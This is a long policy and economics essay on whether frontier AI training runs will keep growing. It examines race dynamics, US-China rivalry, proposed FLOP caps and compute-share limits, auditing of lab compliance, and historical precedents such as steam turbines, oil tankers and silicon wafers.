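**safety = μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams)**

Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, and safety can't go above 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

That model does not include the price of compute, but enmity has much the same role in it as the prize has in the compute contest, because both depend on how much better it is to win than to have someone else win. A clear leader helps in both cases. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be safer the further ahead it is. But Armstrong and colleagues found that fewer teams meant less danger in most cases, whereas in the compute contest fewer labs means more spending by each. Merging labs could therefore make AI development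 safer while making the largest training run bigger.

### The United States and China

Governments may value winning more than any company does, because they expect military and political power as well as profit. In Corchón's model, a competitor's strength depends on its cost divided by how much it values the prize. A government that values winning twice as much as its rivals can pay twice the price for compute and still compete on equal terms. This might help explain why Chinese labs have kept competing despite export controls.

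The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief, particularly among US policymakers and think tanks, that the first country to reach something like artificial general intelligence will win. The article, subtitled "No Winners, Many Losers", disputes this. In a 2026 essay, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI, that they already have a substantial lead in compute, and that their main task is not to waste it.

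In an interview with ChinaTalk about DeepSeek's rise, Amodei said that export controls didn't conflict with his worries about racing, because he was worried about the two countries being equally matched. The contest model gives his view some support. If controls doubled China's price of compute in a race between two equally motivated competitors, Chinese compute would fall by 56% and American compute by 11%. The US government could easily cancel out the small American reduction by treating a lead as a reason to build more.

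Rivalry with China probably affects the size of American runs less than rivalry among American labs does. OpenAI spends many times more on R&D compute than Z.ai does. Alibaba and other large Chinese companies can spend far more than Z.ai, but OpenAI's most immediate threats are Anthropic and Google. China matters more as a reason not to slow down, because an American lab can argue that any pause would help Chinese labs, and a government that accepts this will be reluctant to impose a pause.

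Despite holding talks on AI, neither the United States nor China has announced a limit on training compute, so a lab planning its next run has no reason yet to expect its foreign rivals to hold back. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.

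## Legal limits on the size of runs and on the share of computing spent on them

A law could stop training runs from growing, even if labs had the money, the data and a competitive reason to expand them. No country with a frontier lab has passed such a law. Two existing laws mention the size of a run, but only to decide which developers have extra duties.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for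 managing catastrophic risks.

Neither law caps the size of a training run. A small developer might keep a run just under a threshold to avoid the paperwork, but a lab that spends billions of dollars on compute has little reason to.

### Proposals for a cap

A FLOP cap is a legal limit on the compute used in a single training run. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed an international treaty that would ban developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggested caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. The second cap is about the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips.

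The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, would set a far lower limit. Under its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor smaller runs down to 10²² FLOP, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Because the members would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and check how the owners use them.

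The table shows what a run at each of these limits costs, assuming an H100-class chip that runs at 25% of its peak speed and rents for $2 an hour. At that speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours. The last column also assumes that FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, the lower of the two rates used so far.

| Limit | FLOP | What happens above it | Cost of a run at the limit now | Cost after ten years |
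|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | ban | $2.2 million | $100,000 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | duties | $22 million | $1 million |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | duties | $225 million | $10 million |
| Aguirre's ceiling | 10²⁷ | ban | $2.2 billion | $100 million |

GPT-6 Astra's training run reportedly used just under 10²⁷ FLOP, which is almost exactly Aguirre's limit and nearly a thousand times MIRI's. Aguirre's limit would therefore prevent the next increase in run size, and MIRI's would also ban runs as small as some that labs did years ago.

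### How cheaper computing affects a fixed cap

If governments enforce a cap on the size of training runs, cheaper computing can't lead to runs above the cap, because the largest legal run stays the same size whatever compute costs. A lab's spending on a run of that size falls as fast as the price of compute. But the lab will probably spend much of the savings on other uses of compute.

Suppose the law caps runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a lab has $1 billion a year for final runs. It can afford four runs a year at the cap now and about a hundred a year ten years from now. It could also spend the money on experiments, generating training data or serving customers.

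Many small runs can partly replace a large one, as with DeepSeek's separately trained specialist models, so a cap needs a careful definition of a run. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total, and MIRI's draft has a separate, lower limit for post-training. A lab could still put compute into models that generate training data for the final one, unless the law counted that compute too.

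Falling prices also let more organisations reach the cap. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $225 million today. In ten years it would cost $10 million, or about $4 million if FLOP per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year. Inspectors would then have to watch start-ups, universities and criminals as well as a few labs. The problem is worst for the lowest caps. About 1,600 H100 chips can do 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, so a treaty like MIRI's needs to track chips and can't rely on companies to report their runs.

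### Why a cap would have to fall

Under a fixed cap on the size of training runs, models can still become more capable as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap in three years would match a run using 27 times as much computing with today's methods. To keep capability constant, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year.

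| Years from now | Value of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, in today's FLOP | Cap that would hold capability still | Cost of a run at that falling cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | $225 million |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $3.2 million |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 4.1 × 10²³ | $190,000 |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10³⁰ | 1.7 × 10²¹ | $160 |

The last row is almost certainly too extreme, since methods are unlikely to improve 59,000-fold while labs can train only smaller and smaller models. But even a small business could afford the five-year figure of $190,000, and no government could easily supervise every organisation that can spend that much on computing.

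How bad this problem gets depends on whether a cap also slows the search for better methods, which takes compute too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this with 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the total FLOP of the original experiments and the speed of the hardware. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute in a large run today.

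Barnett counted how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under different limits. About half would have been possible if nobody could use more FLOP than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and about half if nobody could use more than eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so researchers did not have to train a model to test them.

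These limits are stricter than an ordinary FLOP cap because they apply to all the experiments behind an innovation, not just to one run. On this evidence, a cap on single runs would barely have slowed the search for better methods. But half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, and Barnett did not measure how much each one contributed. The true compute requirement could also be higher, because the estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their methods. But researchers under a cap would probably learn to use less compute.

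Newer innovations also take more compute. Among those that needed a meaningful amount, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks a limit at that level might slow progress. The study covers only pre-training, so it offers little evidence about reinforcement learning, where experiments have become much larger.

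### What happens when a cap ends

A temporary cap could lead to a sudden jump afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this happens only if governments lift the cap suddenly or labs evade it, and if progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been without the cap.

Because computing gets cheaper every year, the longer a cap lasts, the larger the possible jump in run size when it ends. With $1 billion for one run, a lab could afford 4.4 times the legal size when a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP begins and 21 times the legal size five years later. Governments could avoid the jump by raising the cap in steps, although labs might struggle to keep investors interested in chips that can't yet be used for a large run.

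A tax would work more gradually. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on a company's total R&D compute and a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap. It also proposes a cap on single runs to make evasion harder. A tax could in principle offset the fall in the price of compute. If FLOP per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, the tax would have to equal 49% of the market price after one year and about 230% after three. Runs would still grow if labs' budgets grew.

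### Limits on the share of compute

A cap on single runs does not limit experiments, so several proposals from 2026 limit research as a whole. The best developed come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, which it published in August, suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

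Companies could easily hide other research in the share of computing reserved for safety. To prevent that, they would have to publish the code and results from this work, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. Companies would also agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, because otherwise a company could have a customer generate training data and send it back.

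In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a simpler rule for the same organisation, under which companies would use at most 15% of their compute for capability research. In its example of a lab without limits, 64% of compute goes to capability research and 19% to customers. The 64% is not a measurement, but it is in line with what OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts suggest.

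Unlike a FLOP cap, a limit on shares does nothing to stop growth. If the lab's total compute grows, its research compute grows at the same rate from a lower starting point. The formula given earlier for how long a falling share can offset growth also gives the time until research compute is back to its old level:

| Yearly growth in the lab's compute | Time for research compute to recover after a cut from 64% to 15% | Share after three years that would hold research compute at its reduced level |
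|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.05 years | 0.2% |
| 2.8-fold | 1.4 years | 0.7% |
| 1.49-fold (flat spending, cheaper chips) | 3.6 years | 4.5% |

A lab whose compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute recently has, would therefore make up for the cut in about a year. After that, it would do more capability research than it did before the limit. A one-off cut in the share doesn't change the growth rate, so the lab would stay about a year behind where it would have been without the limit.

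Larsen and Dean make a similar estimate of the benefit. They think a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. The two figures measure different things, compute and what AI can do, and their close match is partly a coincidence. According to ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, compute in the AI Futures Project's model grows by about 180% a year, or 2.8-fold, and at that rate research compute would take 17 months to recover. But both calculations suggest that a fixed share would cause only a limited delay. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

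The largest run might not shrink at all under such a limit. If a lab uses 64% of its compute for research and a tenth of that for its largest run, the run takes 6.4% of the total. That fits under a 15% cap and leaves 8.6% for experiments. The lab would probably cut both, but it could keep the run at full size if it thought a new model mattered more than new methods. The August proposal allows only 5%, so the run would have to shrink by at least a fifth at first. If total compute grew fourfold a year, the lab could make up for a cut of a fifth in about two months.

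### Amodei's proposals

In September, Amodei called for slower progress, but not for a halt to training. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), went further and set out five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier". According to Parekh's summary, the last principle would block the training or release of models that cross a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security. This could stop a training run, but the limit would depend on the model's capabilities rather than the number of FLOP used to train it.

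The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. It has also delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety and security work was not good enough by January.

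These steps probably harm Anthropic more than they slow AI down. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates their effects with the AI Futures Project's model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest model, so the two sets of results are not independent.

| Measure | Lifland: delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: delay until superintelligence |
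|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days (until dangerous capabilities) | not estimated |

The waiting periods have a limited effect because research continues during them with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The delay to pre-training matters even less, since Anthropic's experiments continue and the eventual run can use their results. The delay may even make the run larger, because a lab whose compute grows fourfold a year can use about 17% more for a run of the same length if it waits six weeks.

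Under a longer delay, unused improvements would pile up. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls this a "software overhang" and warns that it could cause a burst of progress when training resumes, or that China could steal the improvements first. This is the main argument for limiting research compute as well as training runs. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo think a cap on research compute is about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

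### Limits on what a model has learned

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. Labs would promise not to train a model below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

A limit defined by perplexity would avoid the main weakness of a FLOP cap. As methods improve, a lab needs less compute to reach any given perplexity, so the largest permitted pre-training run would shrink automatically, by a factor of about three a year at the recent rate. Regulators would not have to guess how fast methods were improving.

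But perplexity is hard to compare between labs, and Pachocki acknowledges that it misses progress outside pre-training. A lab could stop at the permitted perplexity and put its spare compute into reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that labs could game the measure, for example with a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so had a high perplexity. They think the proposal would help, but less than a limit on research compute.

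### The cost of slowing down

Any delay in AI progress could postpone cures and economic growth. Amodei, who wants a delay, says his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, tries to limit this drawback by making the slowdown conditional. The government would work out which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. IFP's 23 recommendations are mostly preparation, such as better technology for checking how companies use their chips, and at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre. IFP also wants the government to make sure companies can build data centres and get electricity for them. It accepts that AI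 might still improve much faster under its plan than it does now, so the plan gives no particular reason to expect smaller runs.

Supporters of limits on shares reply that labs would lose little money, because they could sell the compute they no longer used for research. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%, a 2.7-fold increase. The effect on revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand. If every lab did this at once, revenue would rise by about 64% at an elasticity of 2, stay the same at 1, and fall by about a third at 0.7. Published estimates of the elasticity for tokens cover that whole range. Labs that are currently short of compute for customers would earn more than these figures suggest, at least at first.

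Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether the compute for safety should come from capability research. In Gan's economic model, a regulator tries to make a catastrophe less likely while limiting how much service customers lose. Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it also makes customers wait longer for better models. Taking it from customers doesn't delay those models. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, using customers' compute for safety research cuts it to 51% in the model. The best rule that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

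Those results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody knows. If progress on safety depends more on time than on chips, Gan's approach would achieve much less. It also wouldn't limit the size of training runs, since capability research would continue at full speed.

### Checking that labs comply

How well a limit works depends on how well compliance can be checked. Lifland argues that nearly every way of slowing AI needs a verified account of all the compute a company uses, because the company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips. Even a waiting period requires this, since auditors have to know that no hidden cluster is running the new model.

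Larsen and Dean describe how such an account might work. The company would record every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long, and sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The definition of capability research matters a great deal because labs have a strong reason to call their work something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI development.

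In supplements on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method would not work against a company determined to cheat. With further measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all the company's compute, a lab that reported 15% could be using 21%. That is 40% more research compute than the rule allows, or about three months of growth at the fourfold rate. So even an imperfect audit would preserve most of the delay, if the 6% estimate is right.

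A FLOP cap needs less judgement than a share limit, because an auditor only has to add up the FLOP in a run and doesn't have to decide what the run is for. But enforcing a cap requires finding every organisation that could do a run above it, which gets harder every year as prices fall. Share limits partly avoid this problem because they would apply to a few frontier companies, and a small firm can't easily match those companies' total research even when chips are cheap.

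### Foreign rivals

The most common objection is that limits on American labs would let China overtake them. The AI Futures Project estimates that American labs lead in capability by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if they stopped. Chinese labs learn partly from American models and methods, so a slowdown in the United States would slow them too. The AI Futures Project adds that the government could end the limits if China came close to taking the lead.

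Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important American lead is in compute, where the United States has about nine times as much as China. If American labs cut capability research from 64% of their compute to 15% while Chinese labs stayed at 64%, the United States would still do about twice as much of this research as China (9 × 15 against 64). With the 5% that the August proposal leaves, it would do only 70% as much as China.

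Parrack also considers the case where China pools its compute and American companies don't. If three American labs split all of their country's compute equally, each would do about 70% as much research as a united Chinese project, even under the looser 15% limit. This seriously weakens the argument from total compute, though Chinese labs currently compete with one another too.

Lifland thinks a safe slowdown would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and therefore favours an immediate pause in AI research followed by an attempt to negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants tighter controls on exports to China so that American labs can be more careful.

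### Prospects

Support for slowing down has grown quickly among AI company leaders. Parekh reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed Amodei's September essay within hours. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, disagreed. A lab that slows down alone risks losing its customers, so the supporters need a rule that also binds their rivals, and they have not agreed on one. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes a fragile consensus in which nobody knows what pacing would involve. He still expects governments to try it soon, and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

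Some critics don't want AI companies to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was ahead when he called for a slowdown. A limit on everyone's progress would tend to protect the leading company.

The signs from Washington are mixed. Parekh writes that the administration called Amodei's first essay a hoax, but Amodei says a later White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a law. Amodei wants any federal law to let states go further, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Congress should not stop states from regulating frontier AI.

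The most widely supported measures would do little to limit the size of training runs. Evaluators, disclosures and short waiting periods still let a lab train as large a model as it can afford. A FLOP cap would stop growth directly, but MIRI's researchers accept that the political will for the treaty they propose does not yet exist. So far, the main practical effect on a frontier run has been that Anthropic delayed its own. The delay will end in January unless the company extends it.

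## Technologies whose largest units stopped growing

An industry can keep growing for decades after its largest unit stops growing. Americans used about twice as much electricity in 2003 as in 1973, although their power companies had given up on the biggest turbines. World oil demand has almost doubled since 1973, but nobody has built a tanker larger than one completed in 1980. Total use of AI computing could likewise keep growing after the largest training run stops growing.

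### Steam turbines

Hirsh and Sovacool, in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, describe how American power companies bought ever larger steam turbines, from 5 megawatts in 1905 to 208 in 1929, 1,000 in 1965 and 1,300 in 1972. Larger turbines made electricity cheaper because a pipe with three times the circumference carries nine times as much steam, and one large turbine needs fewer staff than two small ones. Adjusted for inflation, household prices fell from 544 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 10 cents in 1970.

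Then the technology stopped improving. The most efficient plants turned about 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity but broke down so often that companies went back to less efficient ones. Units above 1,000 megawatts had distorted blades and furnace faults. *Soviet Energy Technologies* explains that a larger turbine has more stages and parts, so it is harder to make reliable.

At about the same time, in the 1970s, fuel and borrowing became much more expensive, and growth in electricity use slowed from 7% a year to about 2.4%. If a utility's customers need 10,000 megawatts and demand grows at 7% a year, they will need the full output of a new 1,300-megawatt unit in under two years. At 2.4%, that takes about five years, and the utility pays interest on the idle capacity in the meantime.

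A 1978 law, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, then helped small plants compete. Many produced less than 100 megawatts and sold their waste heat as well as their power. The share of US generating capacity owned by companies other than traditional utilities rose from 1.5% in 1992 to 34.7% in 2003.

Size had probably lost much of its advantage even before the oil crisis. Christensen and Greene compared US power companies in 1955 and 1970 and found that by 1970 most electricity came from companies so large that further growth would barely have cut their costs. Their study measured companies rather than turbines, so it supports this only indirectly.

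Growth in unit size can resume after a pause. *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies* (Wilson, 2012) finds that no coal-fired unit in the developed countries exceeded 300 megawatts between 1930 and 1955. The record then more than quadrupled in 18 years. A few years without a larger training run would therefore be weak evidence that training runs had stopped growing.

Nuclear reactors had the opposite problem of growing too fast. Power companies had built only about 25 reactors before the rapid growth in size began, compared with over 775 coal-fired units. The size of the largest reactor then increased fivefold in the decade after 1956. According to Wilson, the added complexity raised costs and helped to end the industry's expansion in the late 1970s. AI labs also scale up sharply after only a few full-size training runs, though they do far more small experiments first than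 reactor builders could.

### Ships and aircraft

Oil tankers grew because larger ones carried oil more cheaply. Time magazine reported in the 1960s that shipping a ton of oil from the Persian Gulf to Japan cost $4 in a 45,000-ton ship, $3 in a 75,000-ton ship and $2 in the giant *Tokyo Maru*. Until the mid-1950s, most tankers had to fit through the Suez Canal. When the Suez Crisis closed the canal in 1956, shipowners began building bigger ships, and they continued after it reopened, according to Naval Gazing (2020).

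The table combines figures from The Geography of Transport Systems' *Comparison between a Contemporary and a Second World War Tanker* and The Shipyard Blog's *Knock Nevis*. Deadweight is the weight a ship can carry.

| Year | Ship | Deadweight tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | T2 class | 16,000 |
| 1959 | *Universe Apollo* | just over 100,000 |
| 1966 | *Idemitsu Maru* | 209,000 |
| 1968 | *Universe Ireland* | 332,000 |
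| Late 1970s | *Batillus* class | 555,000 |
| 1980 | *Seawise Giant* | 565,000 |

Marine Link's *Bigger, Bigger . . . Bigger* (1974) projected that the largest ship would approach a million tons by 1980. This was reasonable, since the first tankers above 475,000 tons had arrived in 1973, and growth at the rate since 1959 would have produced a ship of almost exactly a million tons in 1980.

Shipyards never built the expected million-ton ship. War in the Middle East sharply raised oil prices in 1973, in the middle of a decade when shipyards built about 650 very large tankers, according to Marine Link. Expensive oil weakened demand, so owners had little use for more capacity.

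The Geography of Transport Systems concludes that *Seawise Giant*, which needed water 24.6 metres deep, had reached the physical limits of ship size. Shipyards could build such a ship, so the limit was mostly where it could sail. Argus Media (2024) notes that a later generation of giant ships was too wide for the Panama Canal's new locks and could pass through Suez only without cargo. A ship with so few routes has to save a lot on each ton of cargo to be worth building.

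Growth in container ship size also stalled, at nearly 24,000 standard containers, according to Oxford Analytica's *Giant containerships may have reached natural limits*. Maersk, then the largest operator, decided not to go above 20,954. Its decision is the more useful precedent for AI, because the company could have bought a larger ship.

Passenger aircraft also grew early and then levelled off. Boeing's 707 carried 110 to 140 people in 1958, and the much larger 747 followed in 1969. Airbus's A380 came 38 years later and raised the size record only slightly in Wilson's data. Airlines need planes of many sizes, and Wilson finds that the average unit grows more slowly than the largest in such mixed markets. The market for AI models is also mixed, since programmers want the best model and many other customers don't need it.

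The largest turbines, tankers and oil refineries all stopped growing within about a decade of each other, and all faced the same oil shocks, so they are weaker evidence than three independent cases would be.

### The larger silicon wafer

Factories make computer chips on round slices of silicon called wafers, and costs kept falling after wafers stopped growing. A wafer 450 millimetres across has 2.25 times the area of the usual 300-millimetre one. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC planned to introduce the larger size from 2012, as Ferguson (2008) reported in *Intel, Samsung Plan for 450-mm Wafer Transition*, but they never introduced it.

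Shang-Yi Chiang, who ran research at TSMC, says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022) that larger wafers were mainly a way for big companies to squeeze out small ones. Toolmakers would put their newest technology only into machines for the larger size, and small companies couldn't afford those machines.

That had suited TSMC when its rivals were smaller. By 2013 its main rivals were Intel and Samsung, both bigger. TSMC had 6,000 research engineers, and Chiang guessed that Intel had 8,000. If each company put 3,000 engineers on the new wafers, TSMC would have only 3,000 left to compete with Intel's 5,000 on everything else.

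The savings were also smaller than you would expect from the extra area. ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto wafers, said larger wafers would save nothing, because its machine had to expose each chip separately regardless of wafer size. The other toolmakers Chiang consulted also opposed the change. At a private meeting in July 2013, Chiang told Intel that TSMC would give priority to more advanced chips.

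Chiang says that meeting ended the project, but this is one participant's memory nine years later. SemiWiki dates Intel's retreat to 2014 and lists underused factories and an empty new factory building as other reported reasons for it. McGrath (2017) reports in *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* that the companies' joint research programme did not close until the end of 2016.

Chipmakers expanded by building more factories for the existing 300-millimetre wafers. I-Connect007's *Companies Maximize 300mm, 200mm Wafers; Slow Progress on 450mm* projected that 23 more of these factories would be running at the end of 2019 than five years earlier. Computing kept getting cheaper even though wafers did not get larger.

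Like TSMC with its wafers, an AI lab could face a choice between making its training runs larger and making better use of their present size. But a lab can enlarge its runs without its rivals' cooperation, while a new wafer size needs toolmakers and several chip companies to cooperate, so one company's refusal could stop it.

### When buyers have enough

Demand for a whole product can also run out. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) estimated how the price elasticity of demand changed in three American industries.

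| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls these estimates very rough, but the direction is clear in all three. *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* explains that the average adult had one set of clothing in the early nineteenth century. Cheaper cloth let people buy a second set and a third. By the mid-twentieth century most closets were full, and further price cuts raised cloth sales only a little.

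Bessen's model ranks all the possible uses of a product by their value to the buyer. People buy the product for every use that is worth more than the price:

**quantity bought = total of all uses worth more than the price**

Price cuts bring in many new uses while the price is high and most uses are still too expensive, but they add fewer as the price falls and buyers come to have nearly everything they want. Bessen proves that for several common distributions of how much buyers value different uses, the elasticity of demand starts above one and ends below it as the price falls.

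The table shows this calculation for one of them, the exponential distribution, in which elasticity falls in proportion to price. The calculation assumes that elasticity starts at 2 and that FLOP per dollar keeps rising at its present rate, 1.49-fold a year.

| Years | Price | Elasticity | Quantity bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1× | 1× |
| 1.7 | 1/2 | 1 | 2.7× | 1.36× |
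| 3.5 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 4.5× | 1.12× |
| 5.2 | 1/8 | 0.25 | 5.8× | 0.72× |

Spending rises for less than two years and then falls, while use keeps growing. An elasticity measured during the first year would not show the later fall, so present estimates for tokens and cloud computing could miss a similar one.

Lighting followed a similar path over a longer period. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, calculate that between 1800 and 2000 the real price of lighting in Britain fell 3,000-fold and total use rose 40,000-fold, as population and incomes also grew. The price elasticity of demand reached 1.7 in the late nineteenth century and fell rapidly in the twentieth.

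A wax candle gives about 13 lumens of light and a 60-watt bulb about 700, so brighter lamps account for a factor of roughly 50 in that growth. The remaining factor of about 700 came from more people using more lamps for longer. AI could grow the same way, with far more copies of models running but no larger training runs.

Even the coal industry that Jevons described eventually stopped growing. British output peaked at about 280 million tonnes a year in 1913, 48 years after his book, and later fell to levels last seen in the 1700s, according to APNIC's *The Jevons Paradox and Internet centrality* (2025).

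Spending on computers has also had a limit. It rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. Epoch AI finds that the share then fell to about 0.6% after the dot-com crash, even though the price of computing had dropped more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006.

Yet the largest computing installations have kept growing. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, drew 150 kilowatts in 1945. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene has 824 megawatts of capacity, about 5,500 times as much. Much of that growth is recent and came from AI, so computers' falling share of the economy after 2000 was a poor guide to the future size of the largest installation.

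### The fibre-optic bust

Investment can also collapse while people use a technology more than ever. In the four years from the start of 1998, the amount of optical fibre in the ground grew fivefold, according to an Economist article quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003). New equipment also let each fibre carry much more data, so total capacity grew even faster.

Telecom companies were building for much faster growth in internet traffic than actually occurred. Officials and executives repeated a claim that traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew about 12.6-fold a year. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, found that it roughly doubled each year. Over four years, traffic would grow about 25,000-fold at the claimed rate, compared with about 16-fold at the actual rate.

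The crash came in 2000, when investors realised how far capacity exceeded traffic. Many of the newer carriers had built national networks without winning enough customers to pay for them, as eWeek's *The Internet Puzzle* describes, and some filed for bankruptcy. US backbone traffic still grew sevenfold over the next three years, from between 20,000 and 35,000 terabytes a month in December 2000 to between 140,000 and 250,000, according to estimates from the University of Minnesota.

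After British railway shares crashed in the late 1840s, railway traffic and revenue both grew tenfold between 1850 and 1900, while the length of track only tripled.

Divergent Compute's *Jevons or DWDM?* applies the fibre story to AI. It argues that the Jevons paradox is about how much people use, whereas companies have to repay their debts in dollars. If tokens became 90% cheaper and customers bought five times as many, revenue would halve. Cheaper computing can therefore greatly increase use and still leave less money for the next training run.

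AI labs were short of computing in 2026, whereas telecom companies had far too much fibre capacity in 2000. But a shortage can turn into a glut if demand doesn't keep up with the data centres that companies have already ordered, and investors' doubts about demand contributed to the fall in AI shares in November.

A glut of AI chips would make computing cheap for whichever labs survived, but they would have to use the chips quickly. Buried fibre-optic cable stays useful for a long time, but AI chips soon become outdated, because a new one offers about five times as much computing per dollar as one bought four years earlier.

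### Which precedents apply to training runs

Each cause has a rough equivalent in AI:

| What stopped or could stop growth | Where it happened | Equivalent for training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Large units are unreliable | Turbines above 1,000 megawatts | A training method fails at full size |
| The unit no longer fits its surroundings | Tankers and container ships | No single site has enough power |
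| Buyers have enough | Cloth, steel, cars and lighting | Customers won't pay for better models |
| Small units do the job | Power plants after 1978 | Labs use many smaller models |
| Engineers have better things to do | 450-millimetre wafers | Better methods pay more than larger runs |
| Money or the law changes | Turbines in the 1970s, fibre in 2000 | Investors withdraw or governments limit research |

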